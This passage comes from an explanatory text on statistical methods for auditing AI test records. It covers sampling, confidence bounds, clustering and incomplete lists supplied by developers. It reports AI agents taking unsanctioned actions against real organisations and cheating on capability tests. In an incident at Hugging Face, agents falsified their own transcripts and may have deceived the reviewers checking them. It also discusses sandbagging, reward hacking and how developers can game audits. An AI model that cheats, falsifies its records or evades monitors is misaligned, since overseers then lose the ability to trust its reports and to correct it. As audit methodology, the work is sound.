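Two database engineers then checked all 73 flagged queries and 40 randomly chosen queries from each of the other groups. They worked independently, had to run each query, and didn't know which group it came from.

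| Group | Questions | Checked | Defective | Rate | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 | 54.8% | 40 |
| Examined, not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 | 20.0% | 26 |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 23 |
| Total | 508 | 153 | 51 | | 89 |

The weighted estimate is 17.5%, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. The unweighted rate would have been 33%. More than half of the estimated defects are in unflagged questions, so deleting the flagged questions confirmed as defective would leave most of the defects in place.

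The flagged group adds no sampling error because the engineers checked all of it, and three-quarters of the variance comes from the group that the AI reviewer never examined. With the same 153 reviews, Neyman's rule would have assigned about 33 to the flagged group, 47 to the next and 73 to the largest, which would have cut the margin from 5.3 points to about 4.3. But Liu and colleagues designed the audit mainly to test the AI reviewer's flags, which justified checking the whole flagged group.

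Before the engineers gave any verdict, the researchers preregistered that they would count the flags as supported if the defect rate among flagged questions was at least 40% and exceeded the rate among examined but unflagged questions by at least 25 percentage points. The difference was 34.8 points. The researchers added the estimate for the whole suite afterwards. The random draws still support that estimate because the group sizes and sampling probabilities were already fixed, but the researchers could have chosen not to report it.

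### Correcting an automated reviewer's labels

An auditor can use an automated reviewer's flags to divide records into two groups, but can also use its labels directly in the estimate. Suppose an AI reviewer labels all 10,000 records in an archive and calls 6% of them defective. Experts check a random sample of 400 and find 18 defects that the AI reviewer missed and 6 sound records that it called defective. The AI reviewer therefore undercounted defects in the sample by a net 12 records out of 400, or 3 percentage points. Adding this to the original 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9%.

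This method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is the AI label of record *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* the expert's, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in A}(y_i-f_i)$$

The first term has no sampling error because it covers every record. The uncertainty comes from the second term, and it is small when the AI reviewer and the experts rarely disagree. In the example, the margin is 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the experts' sample alone. Without the AI reviewer, the experts would have had to check about 550 records instead of 400 to get the same margin.

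Poor AI labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided that nobody has tuned the AI reviewer on the same expert sample. Such tuning would make the measured errors too small. Unlike a correction based on sensitivity and specificity, the method doesn't assume that the AI reviewer is equally reliable on all kinds of records.

When records are labelled only "defective" or "sound", the AI reviewer's labels improve precision only if the reviewer mislabels fewer records than are defective, roughly. If 1% of records are defective and the AI reviewer mislabels 2%, the corrected interval is about 40% wider than one from the expert sample alone. Using the AI reviewer's labels only to form strata usually avoids this loss.

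*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows why the experts must also check the records that the AI reviewer passes. To estimate how much more remote jobs pay, Farahat used a language model to label 35,618 job postings as remote or not. The model rarely labelled an on-site job as remote, so a check of only the postings it flagged would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, because better-paid jobs tend to have longer postings that mention remote work only once. As a result, the uncorrected estimate of the pay gap was nearly 40% too small.

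Missed cases are hard to find because they are a small part of a large group. In the tenth of the data where remote jobs were rarest, the model flagged 26 postings and left 3,536 unflagged. According to the employers' own entries, 44 of the unflagged postings were remote, so an auditor would have to read about 80 of them to find one. Farahat therefore applied the correction separately within groups of postings and sampled both flagged and unflagged postings in each. The largest unflagged group accounted for most of the uncertainty, and each posting reviewed there could represent 300 postings.

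### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

The usual limits are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so they don't hold if auditors stop as soon as they have seen enough. Each time an auditor extends a failed sample, as the audit firms that double theirs do, a bad set gets another chance to pass. If an auditor starts with 59 records (allowing no defects) and extends a failed sample to 93 (allowing one) and then to 124 (allowing two), a set with exactly 5% defects passes 9.3% of the time instead of 5%.

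A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every review, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore look at the interval as often as they like and stop at any point.

Imaginary bets are one way to build such a sequence. To test whether the defect rate is at least 5%, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each review that the record will be sound. With a suitable stake, a sound record multiplies the gambler's money by 1.04 and a defective one by 0.24. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average.

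Jean Ville proved that in such a game the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore stop when the gambler reaches 20 dollars and declare the rate to be below 5%. The chance of declaring this falsely is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the gambler's total.

| Defects found so far | Records needed, size fixed in advance | Records needed, with freedom to stop at any point |
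|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 77 |
| 1 | 93 | 114 |
| 2 | 124 | 152 |

Keeping the freedom to stop requires about a quarter more reviews here. To get an interval, the auditor runs a similar game in each direction for every possible defect rate and keeps the rates for which no gambler has reached the target. For a two-sided 95% interval the target is 40 dollars, because each direction gets half of the 5% risk. The auditor may change the stakes during the audit but must set each one before seeing the next result.

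### A sequential audit of ImageNet labels

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with the other methods in this section. Its program predicts the error rate in each stratum, updating this prediction after every review. It assigns 70% of the probability of selection by Neyman's rule, using the predicted rates, and 30% in proportion to the number of unchecked records in each stratum. It then corrects for the uneven draws by weighting each reviewed record by the inverse of its selection probability.

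Lin and colleagues tested the method on 30,908 pictures from ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to test image classifiers. Other researchers had already corrected the labels, and 8.09% of the originals were wrong. In each of 100 simulated audits, Lin and colleagues revealed the corrected labels one at a time and stopped when the estimate was within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

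| Method | Median number of checks |
|---|---|
| Older confidence sequence, uniform random draws | 2,216 |
| New confidence sequence, uniform random draws | 1,539 |
| New confidence sequence, draws guided by predictions | 1,394 |
| Size fixed in advance, usual approximate interval | 748 |

The new method needed 822 fewer checks than the older sequence. The better confidence sequence accounted for 677 of these, and choosing records more cleverly for only 145. The pictures formed 964 strata, one for each original label, so the audit checked fewer than two pictures per stratum on average and could learn little about where errors were common. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, with only 46 strata, guided draws reduced checks by 26%, from 814 to 603.

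The fixed sample of 748 is much smaller than any of the sequential samples. That figure relies on a normal approximation and on the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know. Still, it suggests that an auditor who can plan ahead and has no reason to stop early may do better with a fixed sample size.

Guided draws reduced the number of checks needed far more when the goal was a corrected score instead of a defect rate. To measure accuracy on 351 classes of man-made objects, guided draws needed 2,250 checks, while uniform draws needed 7,638. Many label errors don't affect that score, so the program could draw more of the records whose errors do. An auditor of an AI evaluation could likewise prioritize records that could move the model's score across a safety threshold.

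Bad predictions can cancel the gain. When the researchers reversed the program's ranking of the strata in the Kenyan data for just the first 25 reviews, the saving disappeared. When they reversed it throughout, guided draws needed 4,441 reviews, compared with 1,775 for uniform draws. The guarantee on the intervals doesn't depend on the predictions, so poor predictions only create extra work.

### Flags that change and experts who err

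A stratified estimate is valid only if each record keeps the selection probability it had when the auditor drew it. Suppose the auditor in the first example studies the two defects among the unflagged records and improves the scan so that it flags both. If the auditor then moves them to the flagged stratum and gives them its weight of 2, they count as four defects instead of 18, and the estimate falls from 9.8% to 8.4% even though the records are no better. The auditor should freeze the flags before drawing the sample, keep the original weights, or draw a new sample under the new flags. Lin and colleagues can change the selection probabilities during an audit because the program sets each one before it receives the next label.

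All of these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. In the text-to-SQL audit, the two engineers agreed on whether a query was defective in 94.1% of cases, but they worked in the same laboratory as the researchers, and the project lead settled the disagreements. One engineer judged 56.2% of the flagged queries defective, and the other judged 45.2% defective. Six of the queries counted as defective gave the right result on the supplied database and would fail only on other data. The interval of 12.2% to 22.8% does not account for any of this uncertainty.

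Reference labels can be less accurate than the labels they are meant to check. Farahat compared a language model's labels with employers' entries on remote work. When he had the postings read, 86% of the model's apparent false alarms were remote jobs that employers had entered wrongly. He also found inconclusive evidence that a reader who could see the salary judged remote status differently from one who couldn't. To guard against a similar effect, reviewers of AI test records should give their verdict before they see the model's score or the automated flag.

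False alarms by experts distort the estimate most when they occur among unflagged records, because each of those records carries a large weight. In the first example, an expert who wrongly rejects 1% of sound records would add about one false defect to the 100 unflagged records checked, which raises the estimate by 0.9 points. A second expert can quickly recheck every defect reported among the unflagged records, since there are only a few. To find defects that the first expert missed, the second expert also has to recheck a random sample of the records that the first one accepted.

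## What can a sample of safety test runs show about rare or clustered failures?

An auditor can also sample test records to estimate how often the model itself fails, for example by refusing a task, cheating or attacking a system outside the test. The method is the same, but test runs are harder to draw conclusions from than test items. A suite contains each item once, but a developer may run the same task ten or a hundred times and get much the same result each time. The most serious failures may occur only once in thousands of runs. A run also shows only how one version of a model behaved with the tools, instructions and safeguards it had at the time, whereas a wrong answer key stays wrong whichever model is tested.

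### Ten runs of one task

Suppose a developer runs a model ten times on each of 100 tasks, and in about 10% of the 1,000 runs the model deletes files it was told to leave alone. The within-task correlation, *r*, measures how concentrated these failures are in particular tasks. It is 0 if every task carries the same 10% risk, and 1 if ten tasks fail every time and the other 90 never do. It is 0.5 if 18 tasks each have a 55% chance of failing on each run and the other 82 never fail.

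With a correlation of 0.5, an auditor who has seen one run of a task can partly predict the next, so the next run adds less than a run of a new task would. If a single run has variance *σ*², the average of *m* runs of the same task has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

If the runs were independent, only the first factor would apply. The part in brackets is the design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies the variance. Here it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs give as much precision as about 182 independent ones (1,000/5.5). The 95% margin of error around the 10% grows from 1.9 to 4.4 percentage points.

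| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Worth in independent runs (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Repeating the same tasks soon adds little information, because the last column can never exceed the number of tasks divided by *r*, which is 200 for 100 tasks. At the same correlation, the 710 runs that each model made in AISI's study of 71 hacking exercises would give about as much information as 129 independent runs.

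The correction applies if the auditor uses the 100 tasks to draw conclusions about a wider class, such as all the office work a customer might give the model. If the conclusion concerns only the 1,000 records, a simple random sample of them doesn't need the correction, because random selection spreads the sample across the tasks.

Clustering matters again if the auditor draws whole tasks, which saves time because the second transcript of a task is quicker to understand than the first. Suppose the auditor draws ten of the 100 tasks, reads all 100 of their records and finds no failure. If the auditor had drawn 100 records one by one and found no failure, the limit would have been 28 failures in the 1,000 runs, or 2.8%. Ten tasks without a failure show only that at most 24 of the 100 tasks contain one. Those 24 could fail on every run, so the limit on the failure rate is 24%. This limit is conservative,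 but it holds whatever the correlation is, which is useful because the auditor cannot estimate *r* from a sample without failures.

### A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs

If an auditor finds no failures in a sample, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no failures. The limits in the table apply when runs are independent and the reviewer misses nothing.

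| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 in 20 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 36.8% |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.0% |

If runs are independent, 1,000 clean runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of almost 3,000 per million. Even 10,000 runs have a better than one-in-three chance of showing no failures when the true rate is one in 10,000.

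At forty minutes per transcript, reading 30,000 of them would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. The auditor therefore has to use an automated reviewer, and the calculation has to account for the failures it misses. If the reviewer catches 70% of failures, the required number of clean runs rises to about 43,000.

The runs also have to cover enough tasks. If the 30,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 300 times each, they support the limit of 1 in 10,000 only for those 100 tasks. Even though none of the 100 tasks produced a failure, up to 3% of other tasks of the same kind could still produce failures under the same testing.

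An auditor may instead want to know whether an existing archive contains a failure. If exactly one of 10,000 stored runs is a failure, a random sample must contain 9,500 runs to have a 95% chance of including it. Even if 20 of the 141,000 runs in Anthropic's search had involved a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 would have had an 87% chance of missing them all. A targeted search finds such cases more easily, but if it finds none, the auditor can put an upper limit on their number only by knowing how often the search misses them.

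### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It reviewed all the runs with an automated scan and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

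| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The run is the right unit here because an agent that takes one forbidden action may take several more in the same run. Dividing 19 by 122 would not give a valid proportion.

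The 8.2% figure has no sampling error for the 122 runs themselves, because AISI reviewed them all. The interval of 4.0% to 14.6% is useful only for predicting the results of more tests of the same kind, with the same mix of models on the same two ranges, open internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block misuse) switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

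The overall percentage depends a good deal on the mix of models. Mythos 5 made up 35% of the runs. If the runs had been split equally among the seven models, the same rate for each model would have given 3.4% overall. These percentages don't apply to the public versions of the models, which have their filters on. AISI writes that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

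Even for repeat tests, the interval is probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Later agents also found and reused material that an earlier one had left online. If this clustering halved the effective number of runs, the evidence would be equivalent to five failures in 61 runs, with an interval of 2.7% to 18.1%. Clustering also makes the apparent gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less certain. If the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but one agent's conduct may account for much of it.

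The data are even weaker evidence about hacking tasks in general. With 61 runs on each of two ranges and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same range, the design effect is 31, so the 122 runs give about as much information as four independent ones. But AISI's main claim, that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", doesn't depend on a rate, because one well-documented run is enough to show that something can happen.

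### Runs in which the model cheated

AISI kept every run in its count. Evaluators sometimes drop runs that went wrong, which can change a result far more than sampling error does.

In a June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. A model completes tasks of this length half the time, where length is the time a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

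| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as it did in the rest. Suppose a model attempts a hard task ten times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and six attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 50% if the auditor discards those six runs. The 50% figure is right only if the model would have solved the task honestly in half of the discarded runs. If it tends to cheat when it is stuck, it would have solved fewer of them honestly, and discarding them makes it look more capable than it is.

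Discarding runs also removes evidence unevenly. In METR's data, it left no runs for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper end of the interval rises to 11,400 hours.

The other two rules give approximate worst-case bounds on how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes that it would have solved none of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. The bounds are not strict because METR may have missed some cheating, which would count as success under every rule.

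The intervals don't reflect how much the result depends on this choice, because each covers the uncertainty under a single rule. The interval for the usual rule ends at 40 hours, well short of the 71 hours that discarding gives, and the interval for discarding starts above 11.3 hours. An evaluator should therefore fix the rule before the test and publish the results under the alternatives too, as METR did. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It bases its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

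METR also believes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating rate therefore describes the model in this set-up, and a stricter instruction might have changed both the rate and the time horizon.

### Choosing transcripts after an incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the three investigators decided what to read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of the relevant transcripts were millions of tokens long.

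The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much this targeted sample left out, they checked it against a separate source, a copy of the message board through which the supposedly isolated agents had communicated. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for each message's sender in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the senders of three. When OpenAI repeated the search more thoroughly, it found six. A larger check by OpenAI traced 25% of about 300 messages. With an allowance for missed matches, the transcripts seemed to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators' draft warned that they might be missing important events.

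OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some already in the earlier set. It had selected them with one simple text search, meant to catch every agent that had used the message board in the period under study. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random. Their AI reviewers traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, linked six more to an agent in the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts, and could not link the remaining one to any agent.

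METR concluded from this that agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one miss in 100 random draws puts the share at 95.3% or more with 95% confidence. METR estimates that the transcripts record a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many of them have gaps.

An auditor of ordinary test records could use the same method, with a random sample from network logs, to estimate how many runs are missing from a list. But the sampling method has to suit the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. The investigators sampled messages, so an agent that wrote 500 messages was 500 times as likely to come up as one that wrote a single message. Their result is therefore weak evidence about agents that wrote rarely, and no evidence about agents that only read the board or communicated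 elsewhere.

The investigators couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, so they had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol scan them all for twelve kinds of behaviour and rate the most notable passages. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and the investigators read selected excerpts. METR reports that these AI reviewers made several errors that the team took some time to notice. It also could not rule out that the reviewers had been deliberately deceptive, since the same model had taken part in the incident.

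These scans support claims about common behavior better than claims about rare behavior. METR estimates that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, and a moderate number of misclassified transcripts would not change that estimate much. The scans also found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, though none did. With so few cases, the true number could be twice as high if the scans missed only a handful. METR also writes that its scans for deception cannot rule out a few much clearer examples. The results also depend on the scan's criteria. A strict scan found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier, looser scans gave about 50%.

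METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, and it knows of others that its scan missed. All the cases it saw were small and obvious tests. More skilful falsification would have been harder to detect, and random selection does not protect against it, because an auditor who drew an altered record would judge it sound.

The 700 agents were more than half of the 1,200 that used the board, but at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. We can't use either share to estimate how likely a future test is to end in such an attack. The agents shared information and recruited one another, so their decisions to join were closely linked. For that estimate, the attack counts as a single event, however many agents took part.

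### Transcript samples in system cards

Developers describe their own reviews of test records in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each one for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and anything else of concern. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses wherever it gave a sandbagging score above zero or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic reports no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

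If all 1,000 transcripts came from the final model and the grader missed nothing, the upper limit on the model's sandbagging rate would be 0.3%. But the sample mixed four versions: two snapshots from partway through training, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with requests that the public model would refuse. If each version supplied a quarter of the transcripts, 250 came from the final model, and its limit is 1.2%. If the grader also misses half of all sandbagging, the limit is 2.4%. Repeated runs of the same tests would weaken the evidence further.

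The researcher looked only at cases with a raised score, so finding what the grader missed would also take a random sample of the transcripts that scored zero. Sandbagging would still be hard to detect, because a model that does badly on purpose without showing it in its reasoning leaves a transcript that looks like an honest failure. Anthropic limits its conclusion accordingly with the word "explicit".

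Anthropic has also reviewed transcripts on a much larger scale. According to *Reward Hacking*, a web page on the system card for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic examined several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. It used tools that condense transcripts into summaries and then condense the summaries.

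A review of this size can make up for a tool that misses most cases. If a tool catches only one in ten cases of some behaviour and finds none in 300,000 independent transcripts, the upper limit on the behaviour's rate is still about 1 in 10,000, far lower than a perfect reader could establish from 1,000 transcripts. This works only if the tool has some chance of catching each form of the behaviour. If the summaries always leave out one form, the tool will miss it however many transcripts it reviews. Training transcripts also come from a model that is still changing, so a low rate among them may not hold for the version the developer releases.

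## What can be concluded when the developer supplies the records?

An outside auditor usually gets test records from the developer that ran the tests. The developer may know which runs went badly and often has an interest in the result. How much the auditor can conclude depends on who chose the records and whether anyone has compared the list of runs with a source the developer doesn't control.

Suppose a developer made 1,000 test runs. An auditor checks 100 records and finds no defect.

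| How the 100 records were chosen | Highest defect rate for all 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| The developer picked them | 90% |
| The auditor drew them at random from the developer's list of 900 runs | 12.5% (95% confidence), if the auditor knows that 1,000 runs took place |
| The auditor drew them at random from a list of 1,000 that fully matches an independent log | 2.8% (95% confidence) |

If the developer picked the 100 records, the auditor knows only that those 100 are sound. A developer with 900 defective records could have supplied the same 100. A developer's selection can also omit much of the evidence without anyone meaning to hide it. In METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, the transcripts that OpenAI first selected seemed to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity.

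Defects in the records a developer selects are more informative than an absence of defects. If the developer tried to pick 100 good records out of 1,000 and 5 of them are defective, the other 900 are probably no better, so the auditor has reason to expect a defect rate of at least 5%. This inference fails if the developer couldn't tell good records from bad ones, or picked difficult cases on purpose.

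### Random draws from an incomplete list

Suppose the auditor draws the 100 records at random, but from a list that contains only 900 of the 1,000 runs. The 100 unlisted runs cannot be selected. The sample would look the same whether all of them were sound or all were defective, so it provides no evidence about them.

For the 900 listed runs, the hypergeometric formula gives an upper limit of 25 defects, or 2.8%. In the worst case, all 100 unlisted runs are also defective, and the total is 125 defects, or 12.5% of all runs. Even if the auditor checked all 900 listed records and found them sound, the worst case would still be 10%, because the unlisted runs could all be defective.

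The auditor needs a reliable count of the unlisted runs to calculate these figures. The next table keeps the 900 listed runs and the clean sample of 100, and varies the number of unlisted runs.

| Unlisted runs | Highest defect rate for all runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 300 | 27.1% |
| Unknown | No useful limit |

An auditor without that count should limit any conclusion to "the 900 runs on the developer's list" and not extend it to the model's testing as a whole.

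The worst case is too pessimistic if runs are missing for reasons unrelated to their results, for example because a logging server was down for a day. The 2.8% would then apply to all 1,000 runs. But runs also go missing because they crashed, ran too long or had results that someone found embarrassing, and the auditor can't rule this out without seeing some of them. A small sample is often enough. Suppose the developer recovers the 100 missing files, and the auditor draws 30 at random and finds no defect. The auditor can then conclude with 95% confidence that at most 8 of the 100 are defective. The limit of 25 defects among the listed runs also has 95% confidence, so the total is at most 33 of 1,000, or 3.3%, with at least 90% confidence.

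### Checking the list against another source

Financial auditors test for omissions by sampling from documents other than the records being tested. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales samples shipping documents instead of the recorded sales, because goods that left the warehouse should appear in both. To find unrecorded purchases, the auditor can sample later cash payments.

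For AI tests, the equivalent of a shipping document could be a cloud provider's invoice, a log of jobs on the computing cluster or a log of requests to the model. Comparing totals is the quickest check. Suppose the 900 listed runs used 1,800 machine-hours and the invoice shows 2,000. The missing 200 hours could be 100 runs of average length, 20 runs of ten hours each or 400 runs that crashed after thirty minutes. They might also have nothing to do with testing. The gap is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't yet establish how many test runs were left off the list.

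A log with one entry per run allows a more precise check. The auditor needs to compare entries as well as totals, because a list of 1,000 entries could omit some runs and include others twice. Suppose the auditor draws 100 entries at random from a log of 1,000 runs and finds all of them on the developer's list. At 95% confidence, at most 28 logged runs are missing from the list. If 100 records drawn at random from the list also have no defects, at most 28 of the 1,000 listed runs are defective. Even if every missing run is defective, there are at most 56 defects, or 5.6%, with at least 90% confidence. If the log and the list share run numbers, a computer can match every entry, and a perfect match lowers the bound to 2.8%.

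The reliability of this check depends on how independent the source is from the developer. A developer that owns its data centres also writes the usage logs, whereas an outside provider's invoice is harder to alter. Neither source includes runs that a contractor made on another account. Even if the list is complete, the records may be false. In the Hugging Face case, the agents themselves had falsified entries in some transcripts.

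### Safeguards against selection by the developer

Several simple steps make it harder for the audited company to influence the sample. Each leaves a gap that another step has to cover.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list before drawing the random seed | Removing or reordering records to keep bad ones out of the sample | The list may already be incomplete |
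| Number every run at launch | Deleting a bad run unnoticed, since the deletion leaves a gap in the numbers | Someone may start runs outside the numbering software |
| Reconcile the count with logs or invoices | Leaving out runs that never got a number | The developer may control the logs as well |
| Count missing records as defective | Gaining from the loss of a bad record | The rate is too high if the loss was innocent |
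| Request records without notice | Rewriting records before the auditor sees them | Someone may have altered the record earlier |

Whether the list or the seed was fixed first matters because a seed makes a draw repeatable but doesn't show how many draws came before it. If 5% of a large set of records are defective, a random sample of 59 will contain no defective records 4.8% of the time. A developer that tries 20 seeds has a 63% chance of getting at least one such clean sample, and anyone who repeats that draw will get the same clean records.

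To prevent this, the developer can first give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters an entry. The auditor then generates the seed, for instance by rolling dice in front of both parties. Fingerprints of the individual records, taken at the same time, would reveal any later edits, so it matters less whether the developer gets advance notice.

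Accounting standards generally require auditors to count lost documents as defective. Treating missing test records the same way removes one incentive to lose them. The PCAOB also expects the auditor to consider what missing documents imply about management's integrity. Three lost files from the same failed task would deserve more suspicion than three lost in a documented disk failure.

### Publishing the best of many tests

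A complete set of records for one model can still mislead if the developer tested many models and reports only one. Chatbot Arena is a website that publicly ranks AI models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

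The highest of several scores tends to be too high even if all the variants are equally good, because it usually belongs to the luckiest variant. The table shows the average excess when each score has a standard error of 1 point.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 2.0 points |

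Real variants differ in quality, and picking the best one is a normal part of development. The excess comes from using the same score to choose the variant and to report how good it is. A fresh test of the chosen variant removes the excess.

On a test of dangerous capabilities, the lowest score is the most favorable to the developer. In the earlier example, the developer requires extra safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 200 of 1,000 hacking runs. Suppose a model's true success rate is 21% and the runs are independent. One round of 1,000 runs will fall below the threshold about one time in five. If the developer runs five rounds and reports only the lowest score, that score will be below the threshold 69% of the time.

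An auditor who drew records only from the reported round could find all of them sound, because the fault is in the developer's choice of which round to report. The list therefore has to include every round and variant that the developer tested. Numbering runs at launch would also help, provided that all variants share one series of numbers.

### Volunteers and missing answers in forensic science

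For years, American courts have relied on incomplete test records when deciding whether to admit forensic testimony. Judges often consider the method's error rate, which researchers estimate with black-box studies. In these studies, examiners compare items, such as fired bullets, whose true source the researchers know. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) argues that the published rates can't represent the profession, because the examiners volunteered and many of them left comparisons unanswered.

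One of these studies, by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, reported a false positive rate of 0.7% for bullets, with examiners wrongly matching bullets from different sources in 20 of 2,842 comparisons. The study accepted only members of a professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States. When Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a database of court materials, only 38% were both members of the association and public employees. Khan and Carriquiry point out that those 60 are not a representative sample either, but the results show that the study's rules would exclude many people who testify.

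Khan and Carriquiry estimate that examiners left at least 17.9% of the different-source bullet comparisons unanswered. Under their assumptions about how many comparisons each examiner received, that is about 618 of 3,460. The worst-case bounds on the false positive rate for all 3,460 comparisons are therefore 0.6% and 18.4%. The usual 95% interval, which ignores the missing answers, is 0.4% to 1.1% for the answered comparisons.

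In one of Khan and Carriquiry's simulations, the answered comparisons had the same 0.7% false match rate as the real study, while the full set had 3.6%. That would require about 17% of the missing answers to be false matches. The researchers offer the simulation as an illustration, and data that the FBI team released later don't fit it. In those data, every examiner with missing answers had left exactly half unanswered, and every false match came from an examiner with none missing. This looks more like examiners returning one of two packets than skipping the hard comparisons. The missing answers may therefore have biased the rate less than the simulation suggests, but outsiders can't check because the release didn't include the unanswered comparisons.

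A study of palm prints gives more direct evidence that missing answers were related to errors. Of 328 people who enrolled, 185 gave a decision on at least one pair of prints from different sources, and those 185 decided only 63% of the pairs they received. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false matches but were only 18% of the active participants. They were also 29% of the examiners who left more than half of their items blank, compared with 19% of all the examiners in that analysis. If the two groups were equally likely to leave items blank, a share that high would occur about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other groups with high error rates didn't. Two borderline results from four tests are weak evidence, but they suggest that the published error rates are too low.

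To address missing answers, Khan and Carriquiry want researchers to release every item assigned to each examiner, along with the answer or a note that there was none. This resembles a complete list of test runs. The problem of volunteers is harder to solve, because nobody has a list of everyone who examines forensic evidence in the United States. AI developers have an advantage here because their software can record every run when it starts.

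### What the new laws require

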